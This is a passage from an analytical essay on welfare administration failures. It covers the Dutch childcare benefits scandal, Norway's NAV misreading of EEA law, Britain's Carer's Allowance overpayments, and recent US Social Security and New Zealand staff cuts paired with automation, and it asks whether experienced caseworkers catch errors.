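| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €11,520 | about €4,000 |
| Family's own share | €480 | about €8,000 |
| Unpaid | €180 | €180 |
| Benefit to repay | €11,520 | about €4,000 |

The poorer family has to repay 64 times what it failed to pay. If an official had also labelled the parent a fraudster, she would have to repay it all at once, because the division refused payment plans to any such parent who owed more than €3,000. It assumed, without checking, that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. According to Amnesty International, the €3,000 limit was only meant to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

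Politicians had been demanding a tougher approach to fraud since 2011. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The tax administration also had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their cost, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

### The court that agreed

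In Michigan and Australia, judges and tribunal members recognised the error fairly early, but the agencies did not apply those rulings to other people. Dutch parents had a harder problem, because the country's highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, agreed with the tax administration. For years the court held that a parent who could not prove she had paid her whole share of the childcare costs had no right to any of the benefit. It was still rejecting partial awards in March 2017.

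A parent could therefore bring receipts for nearly all of her childcare costs and still lose her appeal. Such losses probably discouraged other parents from appealing, and they gave managers a ready answer to any official who thought the rule was cruel.

It also changes what counts as an error. A caseworker might think it absurd to reclaim €11,520 over €180, but the demand was correct under the court's reading of the law. Quality-control reviewers who applied the same reading would have passed it too.

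In October 2019 the court reversed its position. It ruled that the division could award a parent the part of the benefit that matched what she had paid, and had to consider whether a demand was proportionate. Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime, so the strict rule had never been the only possible reading. The 2020 parliamentary inquiry criticised the administrative courts for helping to keep it in place. A second inquiry, in February 2024, concluded that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed to protect people.

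### What the reviewing official could see

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the best description of the risk-scoring model. The Benefits division had used the model since 2013. Its staff trained the model on past applications, both correct and incorrect, and the model compared each new application with these on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. A scorecard gave each indicator a value, and together these values produced a score between 0 and 1.

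The software approved low-scoring applications automatically. An employee told the authority that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month, but the division said they checked nearly all applications scoring above 0.8 and some just below. The purpose sounded helpful, because catching mistakes before the division paid out would spare parents large repayments later.

The official looked at what the parent had entered and could contact her or ask for documents. The division might withhold the payment during the review. But the official could not see which indicators had raised the score. The tax administration confirmed to the authority that reviewers did not know why the system had selected a case.

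Suppose a file scores 0.9 largely because the nursery is 40 kilometres from the family's home. An official who knew this could phone the mother, learn that she works next to the nursery, and approve the claim. But if the official sees only that the file was selected, she has to search all of it for a fault. If she finds an unsigned contract, the model will seem right, although the signature had nothing to do with the score. Under the strict rule, the family could lose the whole benefit over that one fault.

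Amnesty International calls the model a black box, and it was one for the reviewing official. But others in the tax administration could read the scorecards, which listed every indicator and its value, and they gave eight scorecards to the data protection authority. The division could have shown officials at least the main reasons for a score.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The director of the Benefits division said that being foreign raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. Staff removed the indicator in October 2018, when they retrained the model and found that nationality no longer helped it predict errors. The authority concluded that using the indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reports that the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality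 data.

Reviewers could hardly have noticed from individual files that parents of foreign descent were being checked more often. Noticing it required comparing large numbers of files, as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later did with all applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that these parents had been up to twice as likely to face checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

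The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the highest-scoring applications went to a person, but popular accounts sometimes leave the officials out. For instance, Bhardwaj writes in *Governments are rushing to embrace AI. They should think twice* that the scores fed "automated operations that ordered repayments". The model also caused only part of the harm. At 100 files a month, it would have sent officials about 1,200 a year, too few to account for the tens of thousands of parents Amnesty International describes as affected.

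### Families that officials chose themselves

Many families also came under suspicion through the childcare agencies they used. In 2013 the tax administration set up a team to find organised fraud, and the team often investigated these agencies. In 2014 the Benefits division stopped the benefits of families who used one childminding agency. The National Ombudsman later criticised the division for treating 232 of these families harshly.

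Officials also searched their databases by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people from Ghana, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest", according to Amnesty International.

Experienced staff made these decisions without needing a model. Sparks and Jayaram want to take this kind of discretion away from officials. The decisions also weaken any assumption that a caseworker who knows her files will use that knowledge to protect people.

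### The Palmen memo

In December 2016 a manager asked Sandra Palmen to look into the childminding agency case. She was a legal adviser whose job was to make sure the Benefits division obeyed the law. The division had stopped the families' benefit before asking for documents, and many of the parents could then no longer use childcare.

In March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the division had broken the law in this case. Within days, Palmen wrote in a memo to her managers that the division had acted culpably. She advised it to change course completely and offer the parents compensation in a settlement.

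The division's managers discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March. They set up a working group on compensation and contacted the finance ministry about the case, but Palmen's proposal was not carried out at the time. The consulting firm PwC, which later investigated what happened to the memo, found that the managers had asked the colleague who dealt with the Ombudsman to follow it up. Another manager refused to take part in PwC's investigation.

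That August the Ombudsman gave similar advice in public, recommending that the tax administration apologise to the parents and offer them compensation. Officials then prepared a note on the legal consequences of apologising, *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2017), for the state secretary, the junior minister responsible for the tax administration. So within six months of Palmen's memo, the political leadership had heard much the same criticism from outside.

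Parliament did not see the memo until 2020. Nextens, a publisher for tax professionals, reports that the then state secretary, Alexandra van Huffelen, released it after pressure from the MP Pieter Omtzigt. In the accompanying letter, the tax administration accepted that critical signals from its staff had received attention far too late. According to the letter, officials had not shared the memo with the committee advising the government on the benefits system. They had not given it to the parliamentary inquiry either, because they believed the inquiry had not asked for it.

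The data protection authority had trouble getting accurate information too. In July 2017 the tax administration told it that nationality played no part in selecting parents for extra checks. Almost two years later, the director of the Benefits division admitted that this answer was wrong or incomplete. By then some of the evidence was missing, because the division had not documented how it trained the model before March 2016 and an employee had deleted the results of searches by nationality, citing privacy rules.

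Palmen's memo is further evidence against the third step of the argument. Like the officials who warned about Robodebt, she found the problem, but her managers did not act on her advice. The timing also suggests that insiders and outsiders can depend on each other. A manager had asked her to look at the case months earlier, but she wrote the memo only after a court had given her a firm legal basis.

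### Five thousand jobs and a departure scheme

While this was happening, the tax administration was trying to replace staff with technology. *Onderzoek naar de besluitvormingsprocedures binnen de Belastingdienst*, an official inquiry by Borstlap and Joustra (2017), describes a modernisation plan from May 2015. Under the plan, new technology would make 5,000 jobs unnecessary, most of them administrative, and create 1,500 in fields such as data analysis. The administration had about 28,500 full-time posts, so the plan implied a net loss of roughly one post in eight.

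In December 2015 managers agreed a voluntary departure scheme with the unions. Many more people took it than the managers had expected, and the government began to worry whether the administration could keep up its basic work. A voluntary scheme also lets employees decide who leaves, which makes it hard to keep the people with the most useful experience.

As with Canada's pay advisors, people left before the new technology could do their jobs. The government's *Voortgang implementatie aanbevelingen Commissie onderzoek Belastingdienst* (2017) acknowledged that the departures did not match the planned changes to daily work, and the state secretary had to draw up a recruitment plan.

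None of these investigations links the departures to the benefits scandal, though such a link would fit the five-step argument well. Borstlap and Joustra examined how managers had made decisions about the scheme and reported a year before the scandal became public. Amnesty International's list of causes includes harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and obstruction of investigations, but not a loss of staff.

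The dates are also evidence against a link to the departure scheme. The crackdown on fraud began in 2011, the model came into use in 2013, and the division stopped the benefits of the childminding agency's clients in 2014. The departure scheme came after all of these. It may have slowed the handling of parents' complaints, but that is speculation.

The law, as the courts then read it, allowed the officials who stayed to reclaim the full benefit over a small fault. Their managers needed fraud work to pay for itself, and the model flagged files as suspicious without giving reasons. Under these conditions, even an experienced official was not much of a safeguard. Seeing the reasons for a score would have helped with some files, but officials would still have had to apply the strict rule to any fault they found.

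Human review may still have helped some parents. The count of victims leaves out anyone officials cleared, as it did in Michigan. Experiments with Dutch officials test more directly whether people notice when an algorithm is wrong.

### Compensation, and warnings in the other direction

In 2020 the government decided to compensate the victims, and it later set a minimum of €30,000 each. It expected several thousand people to qualify, but 44,000 have received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

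The article summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven sources say at least 20,000 of these people were not victims. If they are right, the state has paid at least €600 million to people who did not qualify. The government recognised parents as victims if the division had stopped their benefit without first sending a letter giving them a chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that the division's records showed many of these parents had received letters.

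NRC's sources say successive state secretaries did not let staff use the records, partly for fear of appearing to mistreat parents again. Government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate. The ministry replied that people had widely assumed the records were incomplete, and that it could not tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry will not reclaim the money and that the mistake delayed help for real victims.

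If this account is accurate, the finance ministry repeated part of its earlier failure while trying to make up for it. Its leaders again overruled staff who had noticed an error, though this time the error favoured parents.

The government has finished nearly all of its full assessments of parents' cases, according to the progress letter *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (1848.nl, 2026). Many parents who lost more than the standard payments cover are still waiting for extra compensation. They can apply through a government scheme that opened last winter or through SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien.

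In September 2026 Sandra Palmen, the state secretary now in charge of this work, warned that the government might miss its target of making an offer to everyone entitled to extra compensation by the end of 2027. SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to reach at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The MP Moinat (2026) pointed out in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* that parents were waiting 180 days before the foundation started on their claims. Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that in October the government sent parliament a bill that clarifies the steps, deadlines and support available from municipalities.

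The scandal may yet cost the state more money. A court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm that one affected parent's children suffered, in a ruling published on 25 November 2026. On 3 December, three MPs questioned the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). The ruling could matter to many other families, because the scandal affected tens of thousands of children.

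## Failures with experienced staff in place: Norway's welfare agency and Britain's Carer's Allowance

The Dutch tax administration used a risk-scoring model to pick some of its files, but Norway's welfare agency, NAV, harmed people in a similar way without one. NAV officials decided the cases themselves, and for years they wrongly stopped benefits or demanded repayment because recipients had stayed in another European country. Courts sent some recipients to prison. In Britain, software flagged carers who might be receiving money they were not entitled to, but the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) left more than half of these cases unexamined while debts grew. Neither agency had replaced its caseworkers with software, so both cases test the assumption that human administrators would notice an error and act on it.

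### A rule that Norwegian institutions misread

Under Norway's National Insurance Act, people on sickness benefit and two related benefits had to stay in Norway. They could ask permission to go abroad for a limited period, which NAV, the welfare agency, generally took to mean four weeks a year. But Norway is in the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to it, and EEA rules override the Act. An EU social security regulation that Norway adopted on 1 June 2012 gives people a right to these benefits while they stay in another EEA country.

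Suppose a woman too ill to work spent ten weeks with her sister in Denmark while NAV had no appointments or training arranged for her. She would have been entitled to her benefit throughout, but NAV would probably have demanded the ten weeks' money back. If she had made several such trips and the benefit paid during them came to more than about 60,000 kroner, NAV might have reported her to the police for fraud.

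The main account is *Blindsonen* ("The Blind Spot", Norges offentlige utredninger, 2020), the report of an official inquiry. By July 2020 NAV estimated that the error had affected more than 4,000 people. About 1,100 had received wrongful repayment demands, averaging 92,000 kroner, and about 3,000 had wrongly lost some or all of a benefit. NAV thought 75 people might have been wrongly convicted, while prosecutors found legal errors in 89 convictions. Two of the inquiry's seven members dissented, partly over when the unlawful practice began.

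### Why the specialists made the same mistake

NAV's caseworkers did not normally interpret the Act themselves. They followed circulars, instructions that NAV's central directorate wrote to make decisions correct and uniform. The circulars were based on a misreading of the European regulation. In some cases, the directorate checked new text about EEA rules only by sending it to one official with a broad but general knowledge of the subject. The directorate assumed that NAV's appeals unit or the National Insurance Court, a specialist tribunal, would correct any mistakes.

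Prosecutors and judges mostly accepted NAV's account of the law. Very few defence lawyers noticed the European issue, and when one raised it, the court replied that the defendant had to follow "Norwegian rules". The Supreme Court approved a prison sentence for someone who had stayed in another EEA country without permission. Legal scholars had not questioned the practice either. As with the Dutch courts, a claimant who appealed could meet the same misreading of the law at every level.

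This helps explain why so many layers of review achieved so little. If four reviewers each miss an error half the time, and their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it only about 6% of the time. But if they all learned the law from the same circular, they will probably all miss it.

Experience may have made the error harder to see. To a caseworker who had refused a hundred requests for long trips, the rule would have seemed to work each time, because few claimants knew enough to challenge it. The argument's first step is that officials learn what a correct decision looks like by deciding cases, but in Norway this taught them the wrong answer. A newcomer trained in European law might have done better than a colleague with twenty years' experience of sickness benefit.

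NAV employed people who knew European law, but few of them worked on these benefits. In the ministry responsible for NAV, the strongest experts on EEA law worked in a different department from the officials in charge of the benefits. Ministry staff who understood the regulation were shocked to learn how NAV had been interpreting it.

Some officials had nearly identified the problem much earlier. In autumn 2000 the ministry and the directorate discussed how European law limited the requirement to stay in Norway, and several officials understood these limits well. The ministry asked to see a revised circular, never received one and apparently did not follow up. In 2012 the ministry and the directorate learned that NAV had refused sickness benefit to a Norwegian lawyer who was working in Spain. The lawyer sued, and NAV reversed its decision in February 2013. The inquiry considered the reasons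 NAV gave correct, but NAV did not apply them to anyone else.

*Hvem skal passe på rettsstaten?*, a scholarly account of the case, notes that NAV dealt with each warning sign separately. A letter published by Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, describes another missed chance, when a white paper to parliament left out a 2014 study's conclusion that Norway could not enforce the requirement within the EEA.

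Officials in 2000 seem to have understood the law better than those who wrote the circulars in 2012, which suggests that the agency had lost some institutional memory. Several people told the inquiry that reorganisations and staff cuts had weakened the directorate's expertise. The inquiry took no position on whether the cuts were wise, but thought the directorate now lacked the skills and resources it needed. Norway is therefore an imperfect example of failure with experts in place. The agency kept many experienced caseworkers, but may have lost some of the people who could have corrected their instructions.

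It is less clear whether the caseworkers themselves noticed. The inquiry found a few who had raised doubts informally and received no answer. It found no documents in which staff warned that NAV was breaking the law. Kristin Bugge Midthjell, one of the dissenting members, reports that a former caseworker remembered several colleagues saying clearly that the sickness benefit rule conflicted with EEA law. Even on that account, the warnings were much weaker than those Australian officials gave about Robodebt.

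### From a ruling to a crisis

The first clear objection came from judges at the National Insurance Court. On 16 June 2017 NAV's appeals unit received their ruling that the circular misread the regulation. The unit did not send the directorate a note on the problem until November, and the directorate did not treat it as a warning. Other judges at the same court were still upholding NAV's decisions without considering European law, so NAV did not think the court had a settled view.

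In November 2018 the court announced that it would put the question to the EFTA Court, which interprets EEA law for Norway. The directorate then contacted the ministry, which told it in March 2019 to change the practice, but only for future cases. NAV's fraud unit saw the new instructions that summer and pointed out in July that innocent people might have been convicted.

The government made the error public on 28 October 2019, 28 months after the ruling. In the meantime, NAV reported another 33 people to the police, and a court convicted someone as late as 17 September. Better communication would probably have helped more than extra caseworkers, because the appeals unit, the fraud unit and the ministry each had information the others needed.

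### Alerts that nobody opened in Britain

Carer's Allowance supports people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after a disabled person. In 2024–25 it paid £81.90 a week to carers who earned no more than £151 a week after tax and certain expenses. A carer who earned a penny more lost the whole week's payment. A carer who went £1 over the limit every week for a year would earn an extra £52 and have to repay £4,258.80.

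Since 2018 a data-matching system has alerted DWP when payroll data from the tax authority suggest that a carer has earned too much. The National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024) reports that DWP received about 1.9 million alerts in 2022–23 and gave priority to 386,000 of them. It grouped these into 107,500 cases and investigated 50,000. If nobody investigated a case within 187 days, the system deleted it.

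| Financial year | Cases available | Share investigated | Investigations that found or prevented an overpayment | Investigators (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 125,900 | 9% | 39% | 31 |
| 2019–20 | 91,100 | 39% | 38% | 51 |
| 2020–21 | 73,400 | 52% | 19% | 35 |
| 2021–22 | 95,700 | 48% | 29% | 71 |
| 2022–23 | 107,500 | 47% | 25% | 64 |
| 2023–24 (cases for nine months only) | 67,200 | 52% | 30% | 61 |

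In total, staff left about 345,000 cases, or 62%, unexamined, though some carers may appear in more than one year. Three-quarters of the alerts investigated in 2022–23 did not lead staff to find or prevent an overpayment, sometimes because the carer's expenses brought her earnings below the limit. But if only a tenth of the 57,400 cases left unexamined that year involved an overpayment, staff missed about 5,700 overpayments.

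DWP had about twice as many investigators in 2023–24 as in 2018–19, so it had not lost them to automation, but it still had far too few for the number of alerts. The government's internal auditors found that managers had set staffing levels to meet a savings target, which they could reach by investigating about half of the alerts. DWP said that investigating more would have meant taking staff from other work. Yet it estimated that every £1 spent on investigations saved £15.71, so examining more cases might well have paid for itself.

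Total debt from Carer's Allowance overpayments rose from £150.2 million in 2018–19, owed by about 80,000 people, to £251.7 million in 2023–24, owed by about 137,000. Earnings caused 58% of new cases in 2023–24. But the average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019–20 to £988 in 2023–24, probably because DWP was finding overpayments earlier.

The unread alerts may also have made carers less likely to notice the problem themselves. The government-commissioned *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) found that carers often knew DWP received their earnings data. When they heard nothing, they assumed they were following the rules.

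### Guidance that made some of the debts wrong

Reading every alert would not have been enough, because DWP had also misread its own rules. Regulations from 1996 allow officials to average a carer's fluctuating earnings. For example, a carer who earns £120 one week and £180 the next averages £150, just under the old limit. If officials count each week separately, she loses her allowance every second week. If DWP has paid her every week for a year, she owes £2,129.40.

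In 2020 DWP gave its staff internal guidance that allowed averaging only in very narrow circumstances. Some staff told Sayce that they had never seen a case that qualified, or found one only "once in a blue moon". The team that handled the alerts did not routinely average earnings. Sayce concluded that the guidance was inconsistent with the regulations, and that DWP appeared to have written it without testing it or getting wider advice from its policy and legal teams. Meanwhile, the government's website told carers that DWP might average their earnings, and many assumed it would average them over a year.

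As in Norway, experienced staff were following faulty instructions. If DWP had investigated every alert after 2020, it would have found real overpayments sooner but also charged more carers for debts they did not owe.

Carers could ask DWP to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal, though some missed the one-month deadline. In a case reported in the press in early 2025, a tribunal averaged a carer's earnings over a year and found that she owed nothing. Rulings at that level apply only to the person who appealed. Sayce found that DWP had sometimes chosen not to challenge such defeats because a higher tribunal might also rule against it, and that ruling would bind it in similar cases. Australia's Department of Human Services also left unfavourable Robodebt rulings unchallenged.

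DWP had received several warnings. A whistleblower told its most senior official that problems with the allowance remained unresolved, and in 2019 the National Audit Office and parliament's Work and Pensions Committee published reports on the overpayments. DWP improved some of its communications and raised the share of alerts it investigated, but this then stayed at around half. It issued the faulty guidance a year after those reports.

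Sayce recommended that DWP treat debts caused by its unclear rules as its own error and stop recovering them. In *Govt. Response to the IR Carers Allowance*, ministers acknowledged that carers had faced "unexpected debts". *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance* includes an assurance that the issue "doesn't affect many cases". Sayce found that DWP had detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five working claimants between 2019 and 2024, though averaging their earnings would not have changed the result in every case.

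DWP is reassessing overpayments from 10 April 2015 to 2 September 2025, and some carers may get refunds, according to *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*. DWP has also committed to checking every alert. The Work and Pensions Committee returned to the subject in March 2026, when it questioned Sayce and carers' organisations (*Carers benefits beyond the Sayce Review*, 2026).

### Insufficient, but perhaps still necessary

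Both cases show that having experienced staff is not enough, but an agency may still need them. Specialist judges exposed Norway's error by reading the regulation for themselves, and fraud investigators recognised what the error meant for people with convictions. In Britain, someone had to check a carer's expenses to decide whether an alert was right. Without such people, both failures might have lasted longer.

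This is a fair reply, but it does not show that the experts have to be caseworkers, or even work for the agency. The Norwegian judges worked outside NAV, and their advantage was that they checked the circular against the law. Their colleagues at the same court had similar experience and often missed the error. So an agency that wants to catch this kind of error probably needs some people who do not rely on its own guidance to understand the rules.

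The cases also weaken the fourth step of the argument, that errors last longer once the experts have gone. NAV misapplied the 2012 regulation for about seven years with its caseworkers in place, whereas Michigan's automated fraud decisions lasted 22 months and Robodebt lasted just over four years. The comparison is rough because the errors were of different kinds. NAV's mistake also affected far fewer people, about ten a week if the cases were spread evenly, compared with Robodebt's 20,000 letters a week. A slow human error may go unnoticed for longer partly because it affects too few people at once to attract attention.

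### Would software have spread the errors or exposed them?

Software may have helped spread NAV's error. From about 2013, NAV used software to search for people who had submitted their benefit forms from internet addresses abroad. It also searched currency records for people who had spent at least 3,500 kroner in one country within four months. Midthjell found that reports to the police over foreign stays seemed to increase considerably from January 2014. Officials still decided the cases, but the searches gave them more people to apply the wrong rule to.

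Digital forms could also remove exceptions. One NAV team said that when it developed an online application for permission to travel, it considered exempting some EEA citizens who lived elsewhere. It decided the exemption would be too hard to explain and required everyone to apply.

Preparing for automation also gave officials a reason to question the rule. In 2017 the ministry asked NAV to suggest changes to the law that would let software handle more of its work. The directorate considered writing the four-week limit on sickness benefit abroad into the Act. This prompted the appeals unit to warn in a letter that November that the limit might not be valid in the EEA, where most applicants wanted to go. Programmers need a precise rule, and writing one down gives other people something definite to object to. But someone still has to act on the objection, and a four-week limit for one of the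 other benefits became law in January 2018.

If NAV had automated its decisions using the circulars, it would probably have harmed more people, because local offices had applied the rule differently and software would have removed any leniency. But more people might have complained at once, and good digital records would have made the victims easier to find. By July 2020 NAV had gone through 14,409 repayment cases to identify 843 people whose decisions it had to change.

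In Britain, software was already flagging possible overpayments, and more automation could have warned carers sooner. In a three-month trial in 2024, DWP sent about 3,500 text messages to carers whose earnings appeared too high. Nearly 2,000 replied, and DWP identified some 2,500 overpayments. Sayce recommended processing earnings automatically, as Britain already does for Universal Credit, its main benefit for people on low incomes.

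She also wanted clearer rules on averaging. Without them, automation could have made things worse. Under the 2020 guidance, software would have given the carer who earned £120 and £180 in alternate weeks the same false debt that staff gave her, and it would have done this to every carer in her position, including those whose alerts staff never opened.

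## Cutting staff while adopting AI: US Social Security and New Zealand, 2025 and 2026

Norway's and Britain's welfare agencies failed while their caseworkers were still in place. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) and New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) have recently cut staff while giving more work to software. Britain is also restructuring departments around AI. Neither the US nor the New Zealand programme has run long enough to show whether the agency has become worse at noticing errors, and much of what supporters and critics say about them is prediction. But New Zealand has already had one payment error that a member of staff questioned within two days and whose full extent senior managers learned three and a half months later.

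### Who left Social Security

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits. Rodriguez (2026), in *Social Security Has Slashed 14% of Its Workforce Since Early 2025*, reports that the agency has cut 8,000 jobs since January 2025, half of them in roles that deal with the public. That implies a fall from about 57,000 employees to 49,000, the fewest since 1967.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* gives a slightly lower figure for a shorter period, about 7,500 jobs lost by January 2026. More than 3,000 of those jobs involved helping visitors at field offices or answering the national phone line. The centre is a think tank that opposes the cuts, but it used the federal government's personnel data.

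Many of the departures were voluntary, at least formally. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) offered federal employees several months' pay to resign, and SSA then offered its own staff money to resign or retire, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Reassignment Won’t Fix the Largest-Ever Social Security Staffing Cut*. As in the Dutch tax administration, employees largely decided who left. People close to retirement had good reason to accept, and they were probably among the most experienced.

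There is less evidence on how much experience SSA lost. Briefly's *This Trump Administration Move May Cause Lasting Damage to Social Security*, a short news digest, reports that senior career leaders and early-career staff are both scarcer at the agency than at any time in more than twenty years. If so, SSA has lost some of the people who could teach the work and some who would have learned it. That would make the skill slower to rebuild, consistent with the fifth step of the argument. But GAO measured how many staff had long service at the farm research agencies, and Briefly's categories don't show this for the SSA staff who decide claims or correct payments.

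SSA also moved people between jobs. The Strategic Organizing Center, a labour group, found that field offices lost at least 9% of their staff between March 2024 and August 2025. It put the effective loss above 13% because SSA had also told some of the remaining staff to answer national calls. Headcounts can miss this kind of change. If a specialist in complicated overpayments is moved to the phone line, SSA still employs her, but nobody may be doing her old job. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities makes the plausible prediction that the reassignments will leave less experienced staff on the front line.

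The second step of the argument is that software takes over officials' work and managers then cut their posts. At SSA the cuts came instead from a general drive to shrink government, and the agency expanded its use of AI at the same time. The order matters because staff may leave before anyone has shown that the software can do their work, as happened with Canada's Phoenix pay system.

Some of the experienced officials wanted better software. *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025) describes one who had spent 29 years trying to make better use of technology and data. Officials told Hager that DOGE ignored them and pursued quick wins. Hager also reports that Leland Dudek, later the agency's acting head, taped a 20-foot chart of its computer systems to an office wall for the DOGE team, with text almost too small to read. The chart was part of SSA's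 institutional memory, but newcomers could make little use of it without somebody to explain it.

### Shorter waits and unknown accuracy

In a June 2026 letter to members of Congress, SSA commissioner Frank Bisignano said the agency had cut phone waits by 75% under his leadership and served 50% more people, according to ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026). About 2,000 employees had moved into jobs serving the public directly. Fortune (2026) reports that SSA has also expanded its use of automated and AI systems on its public phone lines. Bisignano says callers can use the technology or speak to a person.

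If the figures are right, shorter waits could help people report errors, because someone who gets through in five minutes is more likely to complain than someone who gives up after forty. But average waits can fall because more staff answer calls, software handles the simple ones, or callers hang up. The size of the fall also depends on the starting point. If waits rose from 20 minutes to 40 and then dropped to 10, the agency could report a 75% improvement, although waits had fallen by only 50% from the original 20 minutes.

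Wait times also don't measure whether the answer was right. Suppose a woman who took her pension early asks how much she can earn before SSA reduces it. A wrong answer in two minutes improves the average wait as much as a right one, and she may not discover the mistake until SSA asks for money back. Bisignano's figures cover speed and volume, but to judge the phone AI, outsiders would need to know how often it gives wrong answers and how often callers who ask for a person reach one.

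The findings of SSA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, give both sides some support. According to ABC News, the inspector general found continuing errors in administering benefits and processing claims, but also measurable progress in phone service and in using technology to speed up disability claims. The errors may well have begun before the staff cuts, but someone outside the normal chain of command is still finding mistakes.

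Outsiders may now find it harder to check the service figures. Puresource News, a minor news site, reports that in June 2025 SSA removed phone waits and disability processing times from its website, and that it began sending some calls to field offices other than the ones people had dialled. Rerouting calls could make a faulty rule harder to notice. If sixty people in one town call about the same mistake, their local office may see a pattern, but if the calls go to sixty different offices, each hears about it only once. Software that logged the reason for every call could find the pattern faster than any official, provided somebody checked the results.

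Fortune reports that the changes at SSA have made it much harder to get disability benefits. Any check of finished decisions would miss the harm to disabled people who give up before they apply, because they leave no file.

People who cannot get an agency to correct a mistake often turn to their elected representatives. The Trump administration cut the SSA office that helps members of Congress with constituents' cases by 94%, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Needs to Address the Trump Administration Turmoil*. Claimants can still appeal, but an appeal usually settles only one person's case, while a congressional office that receives many similar complaints can ask whether the agency has a wider problem. The cut is therefore fairly direct evidence that errors have become harder to contest, whether or not they have become harder to detect.

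### New Zealand widens automated decisions

New Zealand's government planned to cut 8,700 public service jobs, according to the Public Service Association's *Government Cuts* (2026). The association, the country's largest trade union, accused ministers of hoping that AI would fill the gap. On 29 May 2026 parliament passed a law that expanded the use of automated decisions in welfare. It used urgency, a procedure that speeds up a bill's passage and can leave little time for scrutiny.

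The law is narrower than some coverage suggested. Despite its headline, 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) includes the ministry's assurance that the changes would not involve generative AI. *Modernising our processes*, a page from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, describes automating decisions that follow set criteria and need no discretion. These systems are rule-based, so the systems in Michigan and Australia are closer precedents than any language model.

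MSD could already automate decisions on certain listed subjects. The bill removed the list, according to the explanatory note in New Zealand Legislation's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, and so allowed the ministry to approve software for a much wider range of decisions. Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), an official disclosure statement, sets out what the ministry planned to automate:

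- If a client confirms that her details are unchanged, software continues her benefit.
- If she does not reply by the deadline, software suspends it.
- If a new medical certificate shows no change, software processes it.
- When a child turns 18, software removes the child from the parent's benefit unless the parent has shown that the child is still dependent and in education.

Officials still step in at some points. For example, if a client has declared no change in her income, housing costs or disability costs for three years, an official must consider whether to ask for more information. This should catch some people who confirm old details without reading them, although the mistake might last up to three years.

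### Safeguards, savings and critics

The law requires MSD to have a standard for automated decisions that covers subjects including accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight. The ministry must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission before approving it. MSD has also promised to tell clients when software has made a decision about them. Clients can ask for a review, which a person will always carry out. The ministry's standard requires an official to be substantially involved in the decision if staff cannot remove or sufficiently reduce an unintended bias.

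Ministers and officials argue that MSD makes millions of decisions a year, many of them simple, and that manual processing causes delays. They say automation would free frontline staff for work such as helping clients find jobs. The government expected the law and an earlier one on annual benefit reviews to save NZ$158 million over five years, after operating costs. But the disclosure statement attributes only about NZ$20.5 million to the new law, all of it from the change for children turning 18. Some of that would come from stopping payments for children who no longer qualify, but some might come from families who do qualify and miss the ministry's letter. The forecast does not separate the two. In Michigan, many people who never replied had done nothing wrong.

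Critics object mainly to how much discretion the law gives the ministry. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* argues that MSD can decide which cases are simple enough to automate, and can rewrite its standard without going back to parliament. The charity adds that telling a disabled client about an automated decision does not help if she lacks the support to challenge it. It reports that the Law Society wanted opaque "black box" systems kept out of decisions on benefit entitlements. Opacity is less of a danger with rule-based software, but the law lets MSD adopt other systems later.

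Some of the doubts came from inside government. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the broad new power, according to the disclosure statement. MSD's quality panel found that an update to the impact analysis only partially met the required standard because consultation had been limited. The ministry finalised the disclosure statement on 7 May, 22 days before the bill passed.

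The Maxim Institute, a conservative think tank, recommended that AI support rather than replace human judgment in decisions affecting people's rights. The Public Service Association, a union, quotes the institute's report to support its own case. Both say the government should slow down, though the union also has members' jobs to defend.

### Pensioners lose their winter payment

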